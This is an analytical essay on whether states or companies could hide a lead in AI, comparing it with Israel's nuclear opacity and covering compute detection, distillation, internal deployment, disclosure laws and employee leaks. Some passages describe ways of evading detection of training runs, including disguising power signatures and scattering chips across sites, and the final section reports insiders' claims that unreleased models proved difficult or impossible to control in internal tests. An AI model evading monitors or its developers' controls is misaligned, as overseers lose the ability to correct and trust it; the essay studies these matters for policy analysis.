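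Better training methods make AI training easier to hide. Parshall uses an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability currently falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, a project with two years to train a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁷ operations today would need much less equipment.

| When the project starts | H100s needed | Power with cooling |
|---|---|---|
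| Now | 19,800 | 32 MW |
| In one year | 6,600 | 11 MW |
| In two years | 2,200 | 3.5 MW |

Within two years the project would be too small for satellites to detect reliably, but by then the same improvements would have given everyone else better models too. A state that only wants today's capability could therefore hide more easily as time passes, while one that wants to stay ahead would probably still need a large site. A state that had found a much better method and kept it secret would be an exception, because it could hold a lead with facilities that look too small to matter.

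### Splitting the run across many sites

In ordinary training, all the chips exchange results after every step, so developers usually put them in one place. In distributed training, separate groups of chips each train their own copy of the model for a number of steps before combining their results. The groups communicate much less, so they can be far apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that if this technique keeps scaling, outsiders could lose the ability to physically detect the largest training runs within a decade, though it is unclear whether distributed training can keep up with the frontier.

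Parshall's smallest islands have 16 H100s and draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as some 20 American homes. No satellite would pick one out. But a project needs many of them, and inspectors only have to find one. If k islands are scattered among N possible sites, and inspectors visit n sites at random, the chance that they miss every island is roughly

$$\left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^k$$

Parshall estimates that 235,000 American sites use enough power to mask an island of this size, and that a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 131 islands. If inspectors made 5,300 visits over two years, or fewer than 3,000 a year, the chance of missing every island would be about 5%. The federal workplace-safety agency already makes about 30,000 visits a year. A run of 10²⁷ operations would need some 1,300 islands, so fewer than 300 visits a year would give the same 5% chance. A run of 10²⁵ operations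 would need only 13 islands, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year. Splitting up therefore protects a small project much better than a large one. The calculation assumes that inspectors never overlook an island at a site they visit.

Electricity records can narrow the search. Most businesses use less power at night, while a training site's use is nearly constant. In one sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a load that steady. Engineers can also compare the power entering a local line with the total on the customers' meters. A persistent gap means that someone is using unmetered electricity. The Canadian utility BC Hydro used this method against cannabis growers who were stealing power, and cut the thefts by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts, about the same as a 16-chip island.

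These methods suit a government looking for a private project on its own territory. Parshall assumes inspectors can trust the meters and leaves aside sites that generate electricity off the grid. If the government itself is hiding the project, it may control the utility and can keep foreign inspectors out. Its rivals would have to fall back on satellites, chip counts and human sources.

### A visible building with a disputed purpose

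A rival could find a data centre and measure its power use exactly without learning what the computers were doing. They could be training a frontier model, running a finished model to answer users (inference), or testing a new method that needs far less computation than existing ones. All three activities can use the same chips and cooling equipment.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can tell AI data centres from other kinds. Epoch AI's analysis of Horinger suggests that they sometimes can, because it found enough cooling for AI in two of the site's three zones but not in the third. Images reveal much less about who is using a site or why. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a Chinese site with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents and says only that the chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Even a known owner may be renting its chips to someone else, as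 the cloud companies that supply OpenAI and Anthropic do. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek intends to use at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia for inference. DeepSeek could later use some of them for training without altering the outside of the building.

A power meter at the site could help show whether the chips are training a model or running inference. During ordinary training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and their power use rises and falls with each cycle. Inference has no such regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector identified at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

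Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of disguising the signal. The most effective hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also increased the computation a model needed to reach the same performance by 93% to 267%.

The power readings came from a simulation, so the method still needs testing at a real data centre. Other equipment whose power use follows a similar cycle could cause a false detection. The method might also miss some forms of training, because a model that learns by attempting problems spends much of its time generating answers, as it would for customers. Even if the method worked, a state that wanted ambiguity would have good reason to refuse the meter.

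Even proof that a site was training a model would not reveal how capable the model was. According to OpenAI, the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face break-in was more capable than a known model of similar scale. A rival judging by the size of OpenAI's data centres would have missed the difference. A rival could just as easily overestimate what a site was doing, and could then attack one that was only answering customers' questions.

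The dispute over Dimona lasted for years even though outsiders had seen the site early. American U-2 spy planes photographed the construction in 1958. In a December 1960 estimate, American intelligence analysts listed research, electricity and plutonium production as possible purposes, and judged that plutonium for weapons was at least one of the main ones. Israel maintained that the reactor was peaceful. The Americans who visited in the 1960s never saw the underground plutonium plant and found no proof of a weapons programme. Vanunu did not describe that plant to the public until 1986.

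But physics limited that dispute. A reactor of this kind makes roughly one gram of plutonium per day for each megawatt of power. At 24 MW for 300 days a year, it would make about 7 kilograms, a little less than the IAEA's figure for one bomb. Many analysts suspect that Israel ran the reactor at a higher power, which would raise the output in proportion, but they can agree on how to calculate it. Computation does not turn into AI capability at a fixed rate. The rate depends on methods that developers keep private, and it changes every year.

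Analysts of Dimona also knew what evidence to look for, because plutonium from the reactor could not be used in a bomb until a chemical plant had separated it. A data centre needs no such second plant, and can train a model one month and serve it to customers the next.

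## What products, papers and company disclosures reveal

Another argument against undeclared AI leads is that rivals can open an account with a developer and try its models, even if they cannot tell from outside what its data centres are doing. Frontier models cost so much that developers depend on customers and investors, who want to see what the models can do before they pay. A company can hardly show its work to millions of customers and keep it from foreign governments, so rivals will know roughly how good the best models are.

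Ben-Gurion and Peres had to raise money for Dimona, but a weapons programme has no customers, so they never had to let buyers test what it produced.

AI companies, by contrast, increasingly depend on sales. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of about eightfold in 2026. This revenue helps pay for the compute behind the next model, so a company that kept its best models off the market would risk slowing its own progress.

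Laboratories can get money in other ways, however. Institutional Investor describes DeepSeek as part hedge fund and part technology company, and a laboratory with a rich parent company has less need to impress outsiders. A government could also fund a laboratory from a secret budget, if it was willing to replace the revenue that now comes from customers.

### What outsiders can see

Once a model is on sale, anyone can test it and compare it with its competitors, without espionage. The research firm SemiAnalysis averaged scores on four benchmarks, counting the best result of each period as 100. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, scored 95.5, and DeepSeek's V3 scored 94.1 that December. By this measure, DeepSeek was about seven months behind what OpenAI was selling.

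Governments and companies often want people to make such comparisons. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times responded in *Washington issues penalty tickets in vain while staring at DeepSeek's taillights* (2026) by citing a public ranking for web programming, in which DeepSeek's newest model had 1,670 points, ahead of Claude Opus 5.

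Many developers also publish a system card for a new model, describing it and reporting its test results. Anthropic did this in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, although it offered the model only to selected partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who complained that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a "fully automatic Gatling gun". Anthropic also reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, who had access to the model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Firefox's code is public, so a careful observer might have noticed the surge even if Anthropic had published nothing.

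Research papers can reveal methods as well as results. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it explained in a paper how it had taught the model to reason. The model tried each problem several times, and the training program reinforced the attempts that scored above the average for that problem. OpenAI had released its own reasoning model, o1, four months earlier but said little about its training.

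Publishing a model's weights reveals even more, because anyone can then run the model without the developer's restrictions and examine how it is built. DeepSeek published the weights of both R1 and V3, the model on which it built R1. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one piece of text, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion pieces. The rule C ≈ 6ND, with N counting only the weights in use, gives

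$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and called their release a deliberate strategy to expand global dependence. A country cannot pursue that strategy and hide the same models.

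Companies that sell shares to the public must also tell investors about serious risks, and may face lawsuits for misleading them. Anthropic's November 2026 statement that it had met its threshold for accelerated research appeared in a securities filing. A rival has good reason to take such a filing more seriously than an advertisement. But investors mainly need to know about money and risk, so a company can usually tell them enough without revealing test scores or training methods.

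Most of this evidence shows only the minimum that a company's models can do. If a product can solve a problem, its maker has a model that can solve it, but the maker may also have a better, unreleased model that can solve problems the product can't.

### Whether laboratories publish less

American companies have kept their methods to themselves for years. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of weights, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and compute. Some discoveries also spread privately before they are published. Buck and Anders write in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws before Google's DeepMind published them. These laws describe how best to divide compute between a larger model and more training text.

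Chinese companies have been more open, but that may be changing. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that they seemed to be moving away from open weights and keeping their best models proprietary. Anthropic is not a neutral source, because it competes with these companies and was arguing for tighter controls on their access to chips. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded in November that China's open-weight strategy had entered a "monetization phase", though DeepSeek's October model still counted as open. Chinese laboratories had never published much about safety. By Anthropic's account, only 3 of the top 13 had released any safety evaluation results as of 2025.

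These few examples suggest that companies increasingly conceal how they build their models while still advertising what the models can do, though a proper count of papers might show something different. That secrecy does little to help a government hide a lead, because the government most needs to hide how well its models perform.

### Distillation

Selling access to a model can also pass on some of its ability, because other developers can train their own models on its answers. This is called distillation. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that major AI companies routinely distil their own models, and that Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models this way. Academics also distil companies' models in their research.

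The procedure is much like ordinary text-prediction training, except that the teacher has written the text. Suppose the teacher answers a question x with the pieces of text y₁ to yₙ. The training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p_S(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

where p_S is the probability that the student gave to each piece the teacher actually wrote. A piece to which the student gave a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the total, and one to which it gave a 90% chance adds only 0.1. The student therefore improves by learning to predict the teacher's answers, and in the process it can pick up the teacher's way of solving problems.

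Distillation takes little text by the standards of AI training. A billion pieces is less than a fifteen-thousandth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1. At a hypothetical price of $25 per million pieces, a billion would cost $25,000. The student's developer still needs a decent model to start from and the chips to train it, so distillation cannot replace a whole AI programme.

In September 2026 the U.S. National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Moonshot alone allegedly distilled 18 American models, including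 Anthropic's Fable 5.

The companies allegedly spread their requests over many accounts and sent them through intermediaries that removed identifying details. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that in some prompts they asked a model to describe the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. Developers often hide that reasoning because it is especially useful for training a student model.

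The agencies wrote of Beijing's role only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on the country's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. The number of requests sent to the teacher models doesn't show how much the student models improved, so it is harder to judge whether distillation is the core of Chinese strategy than whether it happens.

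Nuclear weapons have no close equivalent to AI products that outsiders can buy and learn from. Buying electricity from a nuclear power station could not have taught A. Q. Khan, who later led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, how to enrich uranium. He obtained secret centrifuge designs while working for a contractor in the Netherlands.

Once an AI model is on sale, rivals can distil it by training their own models on its outputs. This makes a lead harder to keep and gives developers a reason not to sell the model. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to train a large model, keep it private, and distil it themselves into the cheaper models they sell. Customers and rivals would then see only the cheaper models.

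Distillation also makes a rival's progress harder to judge. Buck and Anders point out that open-weight developers have probably distilled stronger models, so their methods may be further behind than their test scores suggest. The three agencies recommended that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. A foreign government that tested a model through an account under suspicion could therefore underestimate the model.

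### Models that stay inside the company

Internal deployment is the most serious problem for the argument that commercial products make AI progress visible. A company must show customers something, but it can withhold its best model or delay releasing it. The length of these delays has varied a great deal.

| Model | Earliest known date | Public release or announcement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training finished August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
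| o1 | Early version existed by November 2023 | September 2024 | About 10 months |
| GPT-5 | Outside testing began in July 2025 | August 2025 | At least 3 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | In internal use by 24 February 2026 | Announced 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks |

The dates are not strictly comparable. Buck and Anders count o1's ten months from the first reports of Q*, the project that led to it, so OpenAI may not have had the finished model for that long. For GPT-5, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) could date only the start of METR's testing, and OpenAI's own staff may have had the model earlier. Mythos Preview's six weeks ended with an announcement and a limited release to partners, because Anthropic did not plan a general release.

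On this evidence, a reasonable estimate for recent models is several weeks to a few months. Buck and Anders reach a similar figure by a different method. They guess that knowing everything an employee of a leading company knows would be worth about as much to an outside safety researcher as seeing public information 2.5 months early. They stress that they are unsure, and their guess covers safety research and training methods as well as the models' abilities.

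How much a delay conceals depends on how fast the models are improving. If a company's models improve by r points a month and it releases each one g months late, its best internal model is ahead of its best product by about

$$H = g \times r$$

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have recently risen by about 3 points a month. At that pace, a six-week delay in releasing a model hides 4.5 points of progress, and a ten-month delay hides 30. If progress became twice as fast, the same six-week delay would hide 9 points.

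Competition has probably shortened the delay before release. Buck and Anders think it would now prevent OpenAI from holding back a leading model for seven months, as it did with GPT-4. They expect delays to lengthen again if one company gets far enough ahead, especially if its models are speeding up its own research. That company could keep its best model for itself and still stay ahead of its competitors with weaker products. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20% expected public release.

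Some models never go on sale. The unreleased OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face break-in was for research only, and outsiders learned about it through an accident. They may first learn of other models from their results, as when a company publishes a proof by a model that nobody else can use.

Even a released model can be more useful inside the company. Delaney and colleagues note that staff may use versions without the usual safety filters. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), says companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as the public does. That number is surely imprecise, but extra compute does help, because a model that can make many attempts at each problem solves more problems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) therefore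 recommends disclosure about any model that does sensitive work inside a laboratory, whether or not the public can also use it.

### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic and METR tried a compromise between publishing everything and publishing nothing. From August to October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was accelerating the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from their training and interviews with researchers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

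METR published its conclusions on 5 November. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or three times the earlier rate would not have surprised them. METR roughly estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase.

The main published evidence was an index combining many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The confidence interval for that estimate, 1.5 to 2.8, covered only uncertainty in the models' scores. When METR changed its assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

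METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because the confidential details might help other developers go faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and had the right to disclose whether they depended significantly on redacted material, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

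Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise argue that the rate of progress had not changed. That argument no longer holds once the unreleased internal models are included. An intelligence agency that tracked only Anthropic's products could have missed the acceleration.

Anthropic also stated its estimate more confidently in public than in private. The public version of its August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two, while the private version added that it might plausibly be higher. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In an earlier review (2026), METR found that Anthropic's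 February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey.

The company was more open about whether its models might act against its wishes. Anthropic had the right to redact any passage of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* or block its publication, but it redacted nothing. The review relied only on Anthropic's internal report and was less detailed than the other assessment, so there may have been less to remove. Still, the difference fits the company's stated reason for redacting the other assessment, which was to avoid helping its competitors.

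Anthropic's rivals therefore learned roughly how fast it was improving but little about how to copy it. Israel's policy of nuclear opacity would not allow this much disclosure. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publicly that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, whereas Israeli officials confirm nothing about their country's arsenal. A government that wanted AI opacity would have to stop its companies from making such statements.

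### What disclosure laws require

American states have begun to require some disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the largest models and places its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model.

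Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of catastrophic risks from models in internal use. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has largely the same text but allows only 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the same time. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

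The disclosures these laws require give only indirect evidence of capability. A published framework sets out a company's procedures, and Delaney and colleagues point out that California and New York set no minimum standard for them. Companies publish their report on a model when they release it, and by then outsiders can test the model themselves. The quarterly summary might describe a hidden model, but it goes to state officials, and California exempts it from public-records requests. Companies may also remove trade secrets from what they publish. An incident report could reveal more, because a model that gets around its developer's controls has shown a specific ability.

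European rules might require companies to disclose more. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must tell the European AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop other models. An American company could therefore have to describe part of its internal research to a foreign regulator. But it is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that a company uses only internally.

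These laws would complicate a government's effort to keep a company's lead undeclared, mainly because many people would learn about it, including state officials, auditors and European regulators. The government could avoid most of this disclosure by doing the work in a national laboratory, which state laws of this kind would hardly bind.

### How DeepSeek surprised a government that could read its papers

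All this assumes that rivals closely follow what companies publish, which the American government apparently failed to do in January 2025. DeepSeek released R1 on the 20th, the day of Donald Trump's inauguration. A week later, American shares lost more than $1 trillion in value, and Meyer (2025) reported in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* that the new administration seemed as surprised as investors. Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, later said the intelligence agencies had been "caught off guard", according to Mint's *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models* (2025).

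DeepSeek had hidden very little. In February 2024 it published the group-scoring method it later used to train R1. It let the public try an early version of R1 that November and released V3 with a long technical report in December.

That report also contained the training cost that alarmed investors. DeepSeek wrote that training V3 had taken 2.788 million hours of chip time, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that this figure left out earlier research and experiments, but many people repeated it as the full price of R1. The American agencies objected in September 2026 that the figure also left out the cost of data from distillation.

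Officials had a fairly good estimate of China's lag. Katrina Mulligan, an OpenAI employee, said the company had told members of the National Security Council and others that it believed it was four to six months ahead, according to The Washington Times (2025). R1 came out a little over four months after o1, at the short end of that range. The lag was about 14 months if counted from November 2023, when OpenAI's reasoning project first came to light. Both figures are defensible, but at the time only someone who knew what OpenAI had kept private could have calculated the longer one.

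The surprise therefore owed more to inattention than to secrecy. In a separate article, The Washington Times (2025) reported that Michael Ellis, a senior CIA official, said the intelligence agencies had not historically monitored technological and economic targets effectively enough. A state may enjoy some of the benefits of concealment for a while because its rivals underestimate it, but it cannot count on this for long. DeepSeek's success ended that advantage for China. By September 2026, American agencies were following Chinese AI companies closely enough to list which American models each of six firms had allegedly distilled.

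## What researchers and employees reveal

An AI company that publishes nothing still employs people who can resign, talk to reporters or join a competitor. A government with a hidden lead would need these people to stay quiet, and many of them could find a new job within days. But a leak does not always end a government's official silence. Nuclear weapons programmes controlled their staff far more tightly, yet an Israeli technician leaked more detail than any AI employee has so far, and Israel still kept its official silence afterwards.

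### Who is in on the secret

South Africa's bomb programme was small. *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (2007), a University of Pretoria study, puts its staff at about 70 in the early 1980s and 230 by 1989, when the government ended it. Only about half of the 230 worked directly on the explosives or weapons. The study estimates that about 400 people took part over 23 years, not counting those who enriched the uranium. David Albright, writing for the Institute for Science and International Security, describes a team that worked on the nuclear device at a propulsion laboratory in 1972 and 1973. An official doubted that the laboratory's managers knew what the team was doing.

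Dimona was much larger. Vanunu said it employed 2,700 people, according to the website Nuclear Weapon Archive. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn gave the same figure in 2026, so it may be an old estimate that people keep repeating.

AI companies do not say how many people understand how their best models work, but the author lists of technical papers give a rough idea of how many contributed.

| Programme | People counted | Conditions of work |
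|---|---|---|
| South African weapons | About 230 in 1989 | Native South Africans only |
| Dimona | About 2,700 | Security interview, secrecy contract, limits on foreign travel |
| DeepSeek's R1 | About 200 named contributors | Private employer; some top staff now need approval to travel |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 | More than 3,000 named authors | Private employer; staff of many nationalities |

The author lists are not headcounts, and many of Google's authors worked on only a small part of the model, but the two kinds of project still overlap in size. They differ more in the employer's power over its staff. When Dimona's scientists slowed their work for three months in 2017 over pay, the Israeli government passed emergency regulations to order them back. No American AI company could order its staff back to work. California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, refuses to enforce most contracts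 that bar employees from joining a competitor. After OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he was reinstated, and he returned within days.

Weapons programmes have trouble with former staff too. In March 1994, 16 people who had worked on the South African bomb threatened to reveal secrets "to the highest bidder" unless they got better redundancy terms. Armscor, the state arms company, got a court order to stop them. The Pretoria study found that 71% of the staff who lost their jobs were "very dissatisfied", compared with 6% of those who had resigned.

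### The technician from Dimona

Mordechai Vanunu started work at Dimona in 1977 and became a shift manager in Machon 2, the underground plant that separated plutonium and made bomb components. He also studied at the university in Beersheba, where he got involved in left-wing politics and campaigned for the rights of Arab Israelis. Security officers questioned him about his activism in 1984 and warned him not to disclose anything, but he kept his job. He later smuggled in a camera and took about 60 photographs. He left Dimona in late 1985, during cuts in which about 180 other workers lost their jobs.

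The next year, in Australia, Vanunu met a freelance journalist who offered his story to newspapers. The Sunday Times brought him to London, questioned him at length and showed his evidence to nuclear scientists, including Theodore Taylor, a former designer of American bombs. Its report, *Revealed*, appeared on 5 October 1986 and described a plant that made 40 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for ten bombs. The scientists calculated that Israel had 100 to 200 weapons. Until then, the usual estimate had been about 25, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

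By then Israel had already captured Vanunu. Peres, now prime minister, wanted him back without a quarrel with Britain, so an agent of Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, posed as an American tourist and persuaded Vanunu to fly to Rome with her on 30 September. Three men in a flat there overpowered and drugged him, and an Israeli ship took him home. The government did not admit that it was holding him until 9 November. Vanunu wrote about his abduction on his palm and, on the way to court, pressed it against the van window for photographers to read.

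An Israeli court convicted Mordechai Vanunu of treason and espionage in March 1988, after a closed trial, and sentenced him to 18 years. He served the full term, more than 11 years of it in solitary confinement. Since his release in 2004, Israel has barred him from leaving the country and from speaking to foreigners without permission, and he has gone back to prison for breaking these rules.

On the day the story appeared, Peres repeated to his cabinet Israel's standing pledge not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency report *Peres* (1986) adds that no minister commented and that the Foreign Ministry issued an identical statement. Prosecuting Vanunu came close to confirming his story. *Israel's nuclear ambiguity*, an article on the affair, observes that by promptly putting him on trial, Israel showed how seriously it took his story. But other governments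 could draw that inference privately and carry on as before.

Israelis also learned little from the leak about whether their country had the bomb. MERIP's *Recipe for an Israeli Nuclear Arsenal* (1986) cites a poll from ten years earlier in which 62% were convinced that it did and only 4% believed it did not. Vanunu's evidence mainly changed beliefs about how large and advanced the arsenal was, but it did not settle the size. His figure for plutonium production implies a reactor running at about 150 MW, but Nuclear Weapon Archive reports a consensus of about 70 MW, which would yield some 18 kilograms of plutonium a year. In 1996 a Swedish institute calculated that Israel had made enough plutonium by the end of 1995 for 80 to 150 weapons, fewer than The Sunday Times had estimated in 1986.

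Leaks did much more damage in South Africa. Inspectors who arrived in 1991 found a large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal and suspected a past weapons programme. The press soon reported the stock, then published estimates of its size and descriptions of old weapons buildings. The African National Congress, then negotiating an end to white rule, demanded answers. When President de Klerk finally admitted the programme, he complained that the accusations were "beginning to take on the dimensions of a campaign".

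A leak can ruin a secret by making people suspicious for the first time. Under a policy of opacity, people are already suspicious, so the policy can survive a leak as long as the governments able to demand an answer still prefer not to. A state whose rivals assume it has strong unreleased models therefore has less to fear from an employee who talks than a state with an ability that nobody suspects.

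### How AI knowledge moves

AI researchers change jobs often. When David Robinson left OpenAI in October 2026, he wrote that three and a half years there had made him "among the longest-tenured employees at the company" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In summer 2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and other companies for a new laboratory, and Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

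Researchers and employees who change jobs can help a new employer without taking any documents. A researcher who knows that a training method works, or that three others that seemed promising failed, can save a competitor months of experiments. But this knowledge goes out of date quickly. Buck and Anders guessed that knowing what an insider knows was worth about two and a half months to an outside safety researcher. Google DeepMind has reportedly barred some British staff from working for competitors for up to a year after they leave. If the guess is roughly right, most of what those staff knew would be public before they joined a competitor.

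Some researchers also take their knowledge abroad. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent appointed Yao Shunyu, who had worked at OpenAI, as its chief AI scientist. Others exchange ideas at international conferences, where a conversation may reveal which problems a company's researchers no longer worry about.

Theft can transfer more information at once. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions of the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff about the breach in April 2023, but the public learned of it only from a newspaper report in July 2024.

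Copying the weights would give a thief the finished model. Meta's 800-gigabyte Llama 3.1 would take a little over two hours to copy at 100 megabytes a second. If a company limited outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, the same theft would take more than nine days, and its security staff would have a better chance of noticing. Such limits would not stop an employee from leaving the building with the weights on a drive.

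A spy who steals a model usually tells only the government that sent him. The victim may not know that its lead has gone, and can keep refusing to comment. Theft therefore threatens the lead much more than it threatens the official silence. An employee who resigns and talks to the press threatens the silence more, because the public learns that something exists but rivals get little help in copying it.

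### China's limits on travel

China has begun to treat some AI researchers in private companies the way governments have long treated weapons scientists. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported on 26 May that people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. The report cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters, in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026), could not immediately verify it.

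National rules that took effect in China on 15 September allow the authorities to stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken regulations on importing or exporting technology. In AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), the political scientist Chong Ja Ian warned that officials could define the offences vaguely, and that outsiders would only learn how the rules were used from actual cases.

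Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that the limits now covered the families of some executives at AI and chip companies. According to a summary by Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, spouses and children needed approval even for short trips, though there was no blanket ban and it was unclear how many families the rule affected. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Bloomberg traced official anxiety partly to Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI company, which Beijing later forced Meta to undo. It also suggested that ambitious researchers might leave China early in their careers in response, before they became important enough to restrict.

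The policy would then keep today's leading researchers but drive away some of their successors. The travel limits also do not stop researchers from moving between Chinese companies, and insiders still described the limits to a foreign news agency. The limits may help foreign intelligence services, which could learn whose work Beijing considers important by finding out who needs permission to travel.

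### What employees disclosed in autumn 2026

American AI employees spoke out in unusual numbers in autumn 2026, mostly because they feared that their companies were being reckless. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his charge that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems act as people intend, publicly replied that Coxon was right. He said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

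Robinson then resigned from OpenAI, where he had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He explained his decision in The Atlantic on 3 October, objecting to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He thought this "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable. *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026) reports that he also told a radio interviewer that the company's "culture is broken". OpenAI said it was continuing to improve its safety measures. Around the same time it reportedly dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, though no report connected this with Robinson's departure.

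Neither man published a test score, a training method or an estimate of how far ahead the unreleased models were, so a foreign intelligence officer would have learned little about capability, though a good deal about morale.

On 24 November, the news site Axios published *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources described unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything the companies had released, and said that researchers had found them difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones altogether.

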